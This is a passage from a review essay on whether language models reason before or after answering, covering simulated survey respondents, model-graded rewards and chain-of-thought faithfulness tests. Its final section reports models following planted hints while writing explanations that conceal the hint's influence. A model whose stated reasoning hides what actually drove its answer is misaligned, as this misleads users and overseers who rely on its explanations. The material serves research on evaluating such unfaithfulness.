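where w is the share of long replies, C is accuracy after reasoning and F is accuracy when forced. For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 they measured.

On tasks where reasoning does harm, comparing reasoned answers with direct ones would hide some of that harm if the model also reasoned before some of the direct answers. Liu and colleagues largely avoided this problem with their ten-token limit. Repeating the study on the newest models would be harder, because three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their current flagship models.

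## Housing choices made before or after giving reasons

Researchers can check whether explaining first made a model more accurate at solving a maths problem or classifying a vehicle, but they can't do this for an opinion. Some still use models in place of survey respondents, giving a model someone's profile and having it answer as that person. The prompt may or may not ask for reasons. The one in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), for example, tells a simulated resident of Baltimore to give only short answers with no explanation.

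In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked three models about affordable housing, both directly and with instructions to explain first. Between a fifth and a third of the answers given after an explanation differed from the direct answers.

### Simulated owners and renters

The questions came from a 2024 American survey about affordable housing that might be built two miles or an eighth of a mile from the respondent's home. For each distance, people said, on four-point scales, how much they supported the project and how they would vote on it in a referendum. Among 843 real respondents, average support was 0.47 points lower for the nearer project.

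Cai and colleagues compared answer formats in three fairly small open models: Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, Microsoft's Phi-4 14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. In the main experiment, which did not vary the format, all three models also gave the nearer project less support, by 0.64 points for Qwen, 0.27 for Phi-4 and 0.87 for Gemma.

The simulated respondents were Democrats, Republicans or Independents, and they rented, had a mortgage or owned their home outright. Half saw the questions about the nearer project first. The researchers used five prompts for each of the 18 combinations, or 90 in total. Each model answered every prompt in three separate runs: with only its choices, with a brief explanation after the choice, and with a brief explanation before it. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the researchers could match each explained answer to a direct answer. With four questions per prompt,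 there were 360 pairs for each model in each of the two explanation formats.

| Model and format | Less supportive than direct answer | Same | More supportive | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answer-first | 1.1% | 96.4% | 2.5% | +0.014 |
| Phi, answer-first | 12.5% | 79.4% | 8.1% | −0.044 |
| Gemma, answer-first | 0.8% | 98.6% | 0.6% | −0.003 |
| Qwen, explain-first | 18.3% | 79.4% | 2.2% | −0.161 |
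| Phi, explain-first | 15.3% | 70.3% | 14.4% | −0.011 |
| Gemma, explain-first | 35.3% | 64.7% | 0.0% | −0.356 |

Asking Qwen and Gemma for an explanation after the choice made almost no difference, but asking for one before it made them less supportive of the housing. Gemma changed 35.3 percent of its answers, always toward less support. Its average change was −0.356, so nearly all of the changed answers moved by a single step on the scale.

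### Changes that cancel out

Almost 30 percent of Phi's answers changed when it explained first, but its average hardly moved because about half of those answers became more supportive and half became less supportive.

Ordinary variation between repeated answers could produce the same pattern. Cai and colleagues do not report running the direct format a second time, which would have measured this variation.

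The answer-first results put a rough limit on it. Let m be the probability of a model's most common direct answer to a question. Two direct answers then disagree with a probability of at most

1 − m² = (1 − m)(1 + m) ≤ 2(1 − m)

A direct answer disagrees with an answer in any other format with a probability of at least 1 − m. On average, therefore, direct answers can disagree with each other at most twice as often as they disagree with answer-first ones. This limit is about 3 percent for Gemma, 7 percent for Qwen and 41 percent for Phi. (These are estimates, because the disagreement rates come from a sample.)

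Random variation therefore can't explain the changes in Gemma and Qwen. It could explain all of those in Phi, though there is some evidence that it doesn't. Phi changed more answers when it explained first than when it explained afterwards, and in the main experiment its answers didn't vary at all in at least half of the combinations of group and question. Cai and colleagues conclude that explaining first altered the choices of all three models, but the evidence is strong for Gemma and Qwen and only suggestive for Phi.

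### More mentions of distance

Cai and colleagues also used keywords to count how often the explanations mentioned 11 topics, such as distance, property values and fairness. The models mentioned distance more often when they explained before choosing, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi and 14 for Gemma. When explaining first, Qwen also mentioned neighbourhoods more often and affordability less often, and Phi mentioned uncertainty more often.

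The experiment by Cai and colleagues did not test whether the content of an explanation caused the change in the choice. The instruction to explain first could have affected the explanation and the choice separately. Cai and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that more attention to how close the housing would be reduced the models' support for it.

The differences between models don't support the simple explanation that mentioning distance more often lowers support, either. Phi had the largest increase in mentions of distance but almost no average change in support, while Gemma had the smallest increase in mentions but the largest fall in support. However, three models are too few to establish a pattern, and a keyword count can't distinguish "too close to my home" from "close enough to be useful".

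### No later satisfaction to measure

The housing study resembles experiments in which people analyze their reasons, since there is no correct choice of poster or housing project. But in the poster experiment, the researchers could call the women weeks later and ask whether they were happy with their choice. A simulated renter never lives near the project, so nobody can ask whether she regrets supporting it. The study shows that explaining first changed the models' opinions, but not whether those opinions became worse.

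Unlike the poster experiment, the housing study can show which individual answers changed, because each simulated respondent answered in every format. Cai and colleagues suggest also testing the three formats on people, since the order may not affect real owners and renters as it did the simulated ones.

A model's answer can be checked against an outside standard, such as the answer given by a real person with the same profile. In *SocioBench*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with data from the International Social Survey Programme, which covers more than 30 countries. They gave models detailed profiles of 5,000 respondents and counted how often the simulated answer exactly matched the real one. Random guessing would match about 22 percent of the time.

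| Model | Option only | Reasons and option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.9% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4% | 35.7% |

Asking for reasons slightly lowered accuracy in both models. However, in the sample replies that Wang and colleagues print, Qwen3-32B reasons at length before answering in both conditions. If this was typical, the comparison provides little evidence about how explaining first differs from answering directly.

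This standard is also limited regardless of the format, because two people with the same age, job and politics can disagree about housing. A model could simulate one of them sensibly and still be wrong about the other.

### Arguments written by someone else

In the housing study, each model produced its own reasons, so the researchers could not control them. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) supplied the reasons instead and found that they changed how plausible both people and models considered an answer.

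The researchers took 100 everyday questions from two datasets and selected one correct and one incorrect answer to each. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o wrote an argument for each answer (a bedroom is private and quiet) and one against it (people often share bedrooms). People rated each answer from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely") after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, and 17 models did the same task.

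The researchers compared these ratings with ratings given without any argument. These are the average changes for the 50 general-knowledge questions:

| Raters and answer | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, correct answer | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| People, incorrect answer | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |
| OpenAI models, correct answer | +0.25 | −1.74 | −0.54 |
| OpenAI models, incorrect answer | +1.03 | −0.76 | +0.25 |
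| Other models, correct answer | +0.31 | −1.21 | −0.36 |
| Other models, incorrect answer | +0.92 | −0.47 | +0.30 |

The results for the 50 questions about social situations were similar.

Arguments against an answer lowered ratings in every group. Arguments for an answer raised the models' ratings, but people rated correct answers lower after reading an argument for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious can make it seem doubtful. Someone who reads a paragraph arguing that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio may wonder why the claim needed defending.

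In the first column for people, the changes again cancel out. Supporting arguments changed people's ratings by an average of 0.0 points across correct and incorrect answers, but the average rating rose for 30 percent of the answers and fell for 27 percent. Random variation is a poor explanation, because it would not consistently raise the ratings of incorrect answers and lower those of correct ones.

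Reading arguments also made people worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, though less so when they read both sides than when they read only one. Without arguments, they rated correct answers 1.94 points higher than incorrect ones. The gap was 1.05 points when they read arguments for the answers, 1.32 when they read arguments against them, and 1.46 when they read both.

This comparison has a weakness because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters. If the later raters avoided the ends of the scale more, ratings would fall for correct answers and rise for incorrect ones even if the arguments had no influence. A safer comparison is between people in the new study who read opposite arguments. They rated correct answers 3.91 after an argument for them and 3.28 after an argument against them. For incorrect answers, the ratings were 2.86 and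 1.96. Both differences went in the direction of the arguments, so the content of the arguments did affect the ratings.

This makes it more plausible that the content of the models' explanations influenced their housing choices, but the two situations differ. Palta and colleagues wanted to know whether any model could sway people, so they chose GPT-4o, which had written the most believable arguments in a small test. Its arguments were deliberately one-sided. A model that explains its own view of a housing project can mention both advantages and disadvantages, and may choose reasons that fit an opinion it already has.

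### A model's own earlier answer

In an answer-first reply, the model's choice is already in the text when it writes its reasons. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether a visible earlier choice affects a later one, without asking for reasons.

In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions about which of two latitudes was correct for a city. A second prompt then asked for a final answer. It either showed the model its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". It also described another model's accuracy, between 50 and 100 percent, and either gave that model's answer or hid it. (The other model did not exist, so the researchers could make it agree or disagree whenever they wanted.)

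| Advice | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Opposite answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average, including advice that agreed | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The 12 percent is inferred from the other averages.)

Without advice, the model sometimes changed its answer when its first answer was hidden, but never when it could see it. The changes happened just because the model was answering again with a slightly different prompt. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when they could see them.

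One explanation is that the model copied the visible answer without reconsidering the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Averaged over all types of advice, the model changed these wrong answers 74.5 percent of the time and its own correct answers 8.8 percent of the time. So it did reconsider the question, at least when the right answer was obvious. It might still have relied more on copying when asked for the latitude of an unfamiliar city.

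The effect depended on whose answer the prompt said it was. When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size, Gemma changed it 33.2 percent of the time when it was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden. This difference was not significant, so having an answer in the text was not enough by itself to make Gemma keep it.

Keeping an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose that a model is confident to degree p in its first answer, and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees. If the adviser's errors are independent of the model's, the probability that the first answer is right is

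p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

With p = 0.75 and a = 0.7, this is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.175) ≈ 0.56, so the model should become less confident but keep its answer. It should switch only if the adviser's reliability is higher than the model's confidence in its first answer.

Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with this ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Advice | Average error, first answer hidden | Average error, first answer shown |
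|---|---|---|
| None | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Opposite answer | −0.300 | +0.086 |

A positive number means that the model was too confident. Without advice, seeing its own answer made it overconfident, although it had learned nothing new. But when the advice disagreed, hiding the answer made the model far too willing to give it up, and showing it brought the average much closer to the ideal. The model's attachment to its own answer partly offset its tendency to give in to disagreement. (Errors in opposite directions can cancel in these averages too.)

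Kumaran and colleagues attribute the attachment to a drive for consistency, comparing it to people's tendency to favour options they have already chosen. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* points instead to the chat format, which labels text as the model's or the user's. The six open models tested were up to 26 percent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it was to be correct significantly reduced this overconfidence.

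## Language-model judges that give the verdict first or last

Developers often use one language model, called a language-model judge, to grade another's replies. The judge may write a short critique along with its verdict, and it can write either one first. The order could matter a lot because developers also use these verdicts to train other models.

### From written criteria to a reward

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested the order on open-ended questions about medicine and science. Each question came with a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each. The judge saw the question, one reply and one criterion, and answered true or false to whether the reply met it. A program then combined the verdicts into a reward:

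reward = (total weight of the criteria the reply met) / (total of the positive weights)

Undesirable features have negative weights. Suppose that a rubric for a question about fainting gives 5 points for advising a hospital visit, 3 for asking about medication and −2 for being too long. A long reply that advises a hospital visit but does not ask about medication earns (5 − 2) / 8 = 0.375. If the judge overlooks the advice about the hospital, the reward falls to −2 / 8 = −0.25. (This rubric is invented.)

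The model in training, here called the trainee, wrote eight replies to each question. The training method compares their rewards, then makes the trainee more likely to write replies like those with higher rewards and less likely to write replies like those with lower ones. A mistake by the judge is harmless if it changes all eight rewards by the same amount, because the comparison stays the same. But if the mistake affects only three of the replies, the trainee learns to imitate or avoid those three for no good reason. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that more accurate judges did not always produce better trainees.

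### Three formats

They compared a critique followed by a verdict, a verdict followed by a critique, and a verdict alone. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, and gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI. Each judge trained two small Qwen models, and each trainee took two medical and two scientific tests, which makes 16 combinations. A still larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the tests. These are the average scores out of 100 across the four tests:

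| Trainee and judge | Critique first | Verdict only | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, small judge | 27.0 | 28.6 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, small judge | 41.2 | 41.2 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, larger judge | 28.9 | 28.5 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, larger judge | 41.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 |

Giving the verdict first produced the best trainee in 12 of the 16 combinations, counting two ties. These were all eight combinations with the small judge and four of the eight with the larger one. Compared with giving the critique first, it raised scores by an average of 1.8 points with the small judge and by less than 0.1 with the larger one.

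Many of the 12 wins are too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training and reported the standard deviation of each score. With the small judge, the gap between the verdict-first and critique-first scores was larger than the sum of their standard deviations in five of the eight tests. On one science test, for example, the scores were 34.6 ± 0.2 and 30.2 ± 0.3. With the larger judge, only one gap was that large, and it favoured putting the critique first. The 16 results also come from only eight training set-ups, because each trainee took two tests in the same subject.

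In a follow-up, Qwen2.5-7B was both the judge and the model being trained. Giving the verdict first beat giving the critique first on three of four tests, by a total of 1.4 points, but lost by 3.5 points on the fourth. The evidence that giving the verdict first helps is therefore fairly good for one small judge and weak for the others.

### More accurate or more lenient

Zhang and colleagues also checked the verdicts' accuracy, using the majority vote of three larger models as the correct answer. Verdict first was the most accurate format in five of eight settings. Compared with critique first, it gave credit to more of the replies that deserved it, but also to more that did not.

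A more lenient judge can score higher on accuracy without being any better at telling good replies from bad ones. Suppose that 70 percent of replies deserve credit, and that a judge is right about 80 percent of those and 80 percent of the rest. Its accuracy is 80 percent. A more lenient judge that is right about 88 percent of the deserving replies and 70 percent of the rest has an accuracy of

0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.826

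But d′, which measured how well witnesses could tell the robber from an innocent man, is about 1.7 for both hypothetical judges. If only 40 percent of replies deserved credit, the lenient judge would be less accurate.

The reference labels are also a weak standard because they came from models. One of the three labellers was gpt-oss-120b, which also graded the trainees' tests. If gpt-oss-120b is lenient in the same way as a judge that gives its verdict first, the verdict-first format will look good on both measures.

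In seven of eight settings, the critiques supported the verdicts more often when the verdict came first. As with Ye and Durrett's puzzles, this agreement does not show that the verdicts were right.

### Whether a poor critique misleads the judge

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can anchor the verdict of a weak judge. For instance, if a reply advises calling an ambulance, a small judge might begin its critique by writing that the reply never mentions a hospital. It is then likely to write "false", even if it would have written "true" had it given the verdict first. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a project on security analysis for mobile networks, had its judge give four scores before a short rationale to keep the rationale from influencing them, which seems to reflect the same concern.

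Anchoring would explain why the order mattered more for the small judge, which presumably writes worse critiques. But it can't explain why that judge did better, by an average of one point, when it gave its verdict before a critique than when it gave a verdict alone. In both cases, it had no earlier critique to mislead it. Sin and colleagues found a similar benefit from asking for a justification after the answer, so the request itself may help.

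The larger judge, gpt-oss-20b, is a reasoning model, unlike the small judge, so it may also have reasoned before giving any verdict. Zhang and colleagues turned thinking off in separate experiments that involved no training, but they do not mention doing so for the judges used to train other models. If gpt-oss-20b did reason first, its verdict came after an explanation in all three formats, and there is no need to suppose that stronger judges resist bad critiques.

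A direct test would have the small judge and the larger one each give verdicts after reading the other's critiques. If bad critiques are the problem, the small judge should do better with the larger judge's critiques than with its own.

In another of their comparisons, trainees usually did better when the judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10 than when it answered true or false. However, the rating prompt listed the score before the explanation, while the standard true-or-false prompt listed the explanation first, so some of the apparent benefit of ratings could come from the order.

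### Judges with no explanation at all

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that explaining often made judges more consistent. The judges normally explained before choosing, but in one experiment they gave only the verdict. The study had 13 judges compare pairs of answers to 650 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. A judge was inconsistent if its verdict did not reverse when the answers swapped places, for example if it chose the first answer both times.

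The easy pairs came from six models of very different ability, and the hard pairs all came from one model. These are the percentages of inconsistent pairs for five of the judges and for all 13:

| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
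| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3 | 19.1 | 41.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Average of all 13 | 14.7 | 16.6 | 41.3 | 43.6 |

Without explanations, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on easy pairs, but only 7 did on hard pairs. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation more. But GPT-4o mini did better without one, and the smallest Qwen3 model hardly changed.

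Consistency also differs from accuracy. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and often wrong. The more consistent of the 13 judges tended to make fewer errors on other tests, but this does not show that making a particular judge more consistent would make it more accurate.

Feng and colleagues' result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' because the two studies made different comparisons. Feng and colleagues compared an explanation before the verdict with no explanation, and did not test one after the verdict. Their judges chose between two answers, so they could favour the answer in one position, and an explanation that discusses both answers may reduce that tendency. Zhang and colleagues' judges assessed one reply at a time, so they had no position to favour. Verdicts given alone were the most repeatable in that study, but "repeatable" meant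 that the judge gave the same verdict when asked the identical question again.

What the judge writes before its verdict also seems to matter. Feng and colleagues found that inconsistency fell by 16.1 percent when a judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and used it for every pair. They infer that judges otherwise change their criteria from pair to pair. Levine and colleagues found a similar instability in people, who weighted the features of faces less consistently when they gave reasons.

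### How reasoning narrows the scores

The probabilities a judge assigns to different scores can also show how sure it is. Suppose a judge rates two replies from 1 to 9. For reply A, it assigns a 60 percent probability to a score of 7 and 40 percent to an 8. For reply B, it assigns 60 percent to a 7 and 40 percent to a 6. The replies tie if we compare their most likely scores, which are both 7, but their average scores are 7.4 and 6.6, so the judge slightly prefers A.

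Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that reasoning before scoring removes much of the information in a judge's score probabilities. When GPT-4o scored single replies on RewardBench, a set of human preferences between replies, reasoning first reduced the standard deviation of its score probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reasoning narrowed the spread in every comparison they report.

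A narrower spread does not have to mean that the judge has become more certain overall. Each run contains only one explanation, and the scores vary both within and between explanations:

total variance = average variance within each explanation + variance between the explanations' average scores

Half of a judge's possible explanations might stress an omission and always lead to a score of 4, while the other half praise the clarity and always lead to 8. The scores would then have no spread within a single run, but a standard deviation of 2 points across runs. The judge would look certain in any one run only because it happened to start on one line of argument. Averaging the scores from many runs could recover the lost information, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

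They did compare the judges' preferences with people's. These are the percentages of correct preferences on RewardBench, using average scores or probabilities:

| Judge | Scoring one reply, reasoning first | Scoring one reply, direct | Choosing between two, reasoning first | Choosing between two, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
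| Mistral 7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

The three small judges did worse after reasoning when they scored one reply at a time, but better when they chose between two. This helps reconcile the other two studies, since the small judge that did better with the verdict first was scoring single replies, and the judges that became less consistent without explanations were comparing pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two replies is harder for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of information.

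The match is only partial, because a true-or-false verdict in text does not use the probabilities. When Wang and colleagues used only the most likely score, dropping the reasoning improved single-reply accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 6.5 when they used the average score. They also tried only one reasoning prompt for each type of judgment.

Reading a verdict from a judge's token probabilities can mislead, because the judge may not have been about to give a verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) told small judges to answer with a single character. On a set of difficult technical questions, three Qwen3 models would still have started with something other than a verdict on 12 to 49 percent of response pairs. Taking the more probable verdict anyway nearly always selected the response that came first. On 924 such pairs, this forced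 verdict was inconsistent 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 47.5 percent when the judge could write before deciding.

The forced reading changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so it probably doesn't undermine the accuracy figures from Wang and colleagues. It matters more for studies of consistency. Villuri and colleagues also found that judges sometimes opened with one verdict and then argued for the other, in up to 5.5 percent of the replies they checked. A program that reads only the opening verdict would miss the switch.

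### Labels on equivalent summaries

Judges can also respond to information unrelated to quality. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) had five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters compare pairs of summaries while the researchers changed only the labels. One label credited a summary to a language model, and the other credited a summary to an older type of program. The researchers showed the labels as they were, swapped them, replaced them with meaningless badges, or left them out. In most of the tests, a single model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so even the unswapped labels did not reflect a real difference in quality.

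The ordinary judges gave a verdict and then a brief explanation. These are the percentages of 1,000 comparisons in which they preferred summary 1, which had the language-model label in the "true" condition:

| Judge | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Meaningless badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 100 | 80 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 86 | 76 | 68 |
| Mistral 7B | 55 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
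| Qwen2.5 7B | 46 | 75 | 75 | 23 |
| Zephyr 7B | 51 | 100 | 100 | 92 |

The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but favouring language models can't be the whole reason. If it were, swapping the labels should have made the judges prefer summary 2, but all five still preferred summary 1. Tapwal and colleagues call this result negligible anchoring in one place and strong anchoring in another. The experiment does not show why adding labels changed the judgments.

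Giving the judges four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency) did not solve the problem. They then called most unlabelled pairs a tie, but with true labels they preferred summary 1 in 66 to 92 percent of comparisons. The printed prompt asks for the verdict first and the explanation second, although Tapwal and colleagues present this as reasoning before the verdict, so it is a poor test of whether the order matters.

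In their remedy, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and is not allowed to give a verdict yet. It then scores both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only those notes, which it can no longer change. The totals determine the verdict.

With this method, the judges called 82 to 94 percent of pairs a tie, whatever the labels. Most of the pairs probably were ties, because two people who checked 100 of them called 94 and 92 ties. The large number of ties doesn't seem to mask an effect of the labels, because among the remaining verdicts from all five judges, 51 percent favoured summary 1 without labels and 52 percent with true labels.

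The method also helped when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The padding made ordinary judges choose that summary 4 to 11 percentage points more often, and judges with the four criteria 9 to 14 points more often. With fixed notes, the increase was at most 2 points. The padding result matters more in practice than the result for labels, because a developer could remove the labels.

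This can be reconciled with the finding that a small judge does better when its critique comes last, because the notes are more restricted than an ordinary critique. They cover set criteria, have to quote the text and cannot argue for a verdict, whereas an ordinary critique explains why a reply does or doesn't meet a criterion. The notes therefore give the judge less opportunity to produce arguments that sway its own verdict. They are worth testing in training, where the trainee learns only from differences between rewards, so a judge that nearly always finds a tie would be useless.

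Tapwal and colleagues used pairs of equivalent summaries, so their results cannot show whether the method still picks the better summary when there is one. They also report no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and they tested only summaries. Their method changes several things at once, so the notes may not explain all of the improvement. Adding up whole-number scores for two similar summaries will often produce a tie, and the labels might have no more effect on a judge that scored the summaries the same way without writing notes.

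## Testing with planted hints whether the explanation causes the answer

Labels changed the verdicts of language-model judges even when the summaries were equivalent. Researchers test explanations in a similar way: they plant a hint in a question, see whether the answer moves towards it, and check whether the explanation mentions it. In other experiments, they alter the explanation to see whether the answer depends on it.

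### Hints that explanations leave out

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. Models often chose the hinted option and wrote reasoning to support it, without mentioning the hint. Hints towards wrong options lowered accuracy by up to 36 percent, according to *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026).

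Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, give an example in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, answered a question about how an oil spill affects the nutrients available to plants. Without a hint, the model reasoned that oil spills usually reduce these nutrients, which supported option A. With a hint towards B, it reasoned that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients. A reader who saw only one of these explanations might find it convincing.

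Chua and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-3.5 chose a particular wrong option when something in the prompt pointed to it:

| Hint towards a wrong option | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact about the option's first letter | 14 |
| The user suggests the option | 23 |
| The chat shows the model already giving that answer | 33 |
| A black square marks it, as it marked the correct answers in the examples | 52 |
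| The user supplies an argument for it | 67 |

They also read 1,040 answers in which GPT-3.5 or one of two retrained versions of it followed a hint. For most kinds of hint, they found no explanation that mentioned the hint's influence. GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in 4 percent of cases.

Some explanations rightly leave out the hint, however, because the model would have given the same answer without it. Suppose a model picks wrong option B on 15 of 100 questions without a hint and on 38 with a hint toward B. If the hint never pushes the model away from B, 15 of those 38 answers would have been B anyway. A model that mentioned the hint whenever it changed the answer would do so in the other 23 cases, or about 61 percent of the 38, so a rate of 4 percent is still far too low. The nylon stockings experiment needs the same adjustment.

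Another of their tests started from correct answers that GPT-3.5 had given without reasoning. The user asked "Are you sure?" and had the model reason before answering again, and the model changed half of its correct answers. The result doesn't show that reasoning was responsible, because the user's question may itself have led the model to change its answers. A control in which the model reasoned before answering again, but wasn't asked "Are you sure?", would have helped separate the two effects.

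### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the explanation

A hint test can show that an explanation left out a cause, but not whether the explanation helped to produce the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested this by changing what a model with 175 billion parameters had written. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used eight sets of multiple-choice questions. One question reads roughly as follows:

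30% of all Huhulians own at least one TV. Of these, 24% own at least four. What percentage of Huhulians own at least four?

The model wrote that 24 percent of 30 percent is 7.2 percent, and chose that option. The researchers then changed "24%" to "20%" in its reasoning and had it continue from there. It calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. The question still gave the correct figure, so the answer must have depended on the written steps.

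They also cut explanations off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately, replaced explanations with rows of dots, and had another model reword them. Each result has more than one possible meaning:

| Change to the explanation | If the answer or accuracy changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | The missing text mattered | The answer was already settled, or the model could finish the working silently |
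| Insert an error | The model relied on the text | The model ignored the error, or noticed and corrected it |
| Replace it with dots | The content mattered, or the dots confused the model | The model did not need the content |
| Reword it | The exact wording mattered, or the rewording lost something | The meaning was enough |

The results varied widely between tasks. The last two columns below show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the explanation or inserted an error.

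| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The explanation clearly affected the answer on algebra but hardly affected it on easy science questions, probably because the model could answer those without it. On the logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet cutting it short often changed the answer, so many of the changes must have cancelled each other out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

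Some of the changes after an inserted error may be ordinary variation, because the model wrote the rest of its explanation afresh.

Smaller models also seemed to depend more on their explanations. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. The researchers describe the larger models' reasoning as less faithful, but the test measured only whether reasoning changed the answer. A large model that knows a fact can reach an answer without writing out its reason first, and still give its real reason when it explains the answer. The researchers acknowledge that reasoning produced after a conclusion can be faithful, and that they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers.

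A test that plants mistakes can penalise good behaviour. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* points out that a model that notices a planted mistake and gives the right answer anyway is probably doing what its users want. But the test counts the explanation as unfaithful because the answer no longer follows from the text.

### Length, content and the line that states the answer

Rows of dots did not improve accuracy on any of the eight tasks, much as Wei and colleagues had found with maths problems. This is evidence against the idea that models benefit simply from having more text before the answer. It isn't conclusive, because the model had not learned to use the dots, and other researchers have trained models to benefit from meaningless filler on some tasks.

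In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) had models rewrite real explanations in a shorter and a longer form with the same facts, operations and intermediate results. They then hid the numbers so that the model reading an explanation could not copy the answer. The longer form typically raised accuracy by one to four percentage points, though many of the individual gains could have been due to chance. When they hid as many numbers as possible, filler of the same length produced none of the gain.

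Because a rewritten explanation may differ from anything the model would have produced itself, Wang and Reid also compared pairs of a model's own explanations that followed the same plan but differed in length. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer explanation lowered accuracy on maths problems by only 0.5 points. In the models that did gain from length, the extra text in successful explanations more often included checks of the work, while elaboration alone made no difference. Both comparisons suggest that an explanation's content matters more than its length.

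Many explanations end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and this line can largely determine the results of these tests. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found that small models often follow it. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B 300 school maths problems with worked solutions. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 points when Garcia first removed the line stating the answer.

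In another test, the reasoning steps were correct but the last line gave a wrong answer. Models with about seven billion parameters got almost none of these problems right. Larger models were less affected, and Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong last line only about 1 percent of the time.

A large drop after corrupting the end of an explanation may therefore mean only that the model copied the wrong answer. This is less of a problem for the Huhulian example, because the model wrote the wrong final line itself after reading the planted error, so the error did affect its conclusion. But a test that cuts off the last sentence often removes the stated answer as well as the last step of reasoning.

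### Whether reasoning models disclose hints

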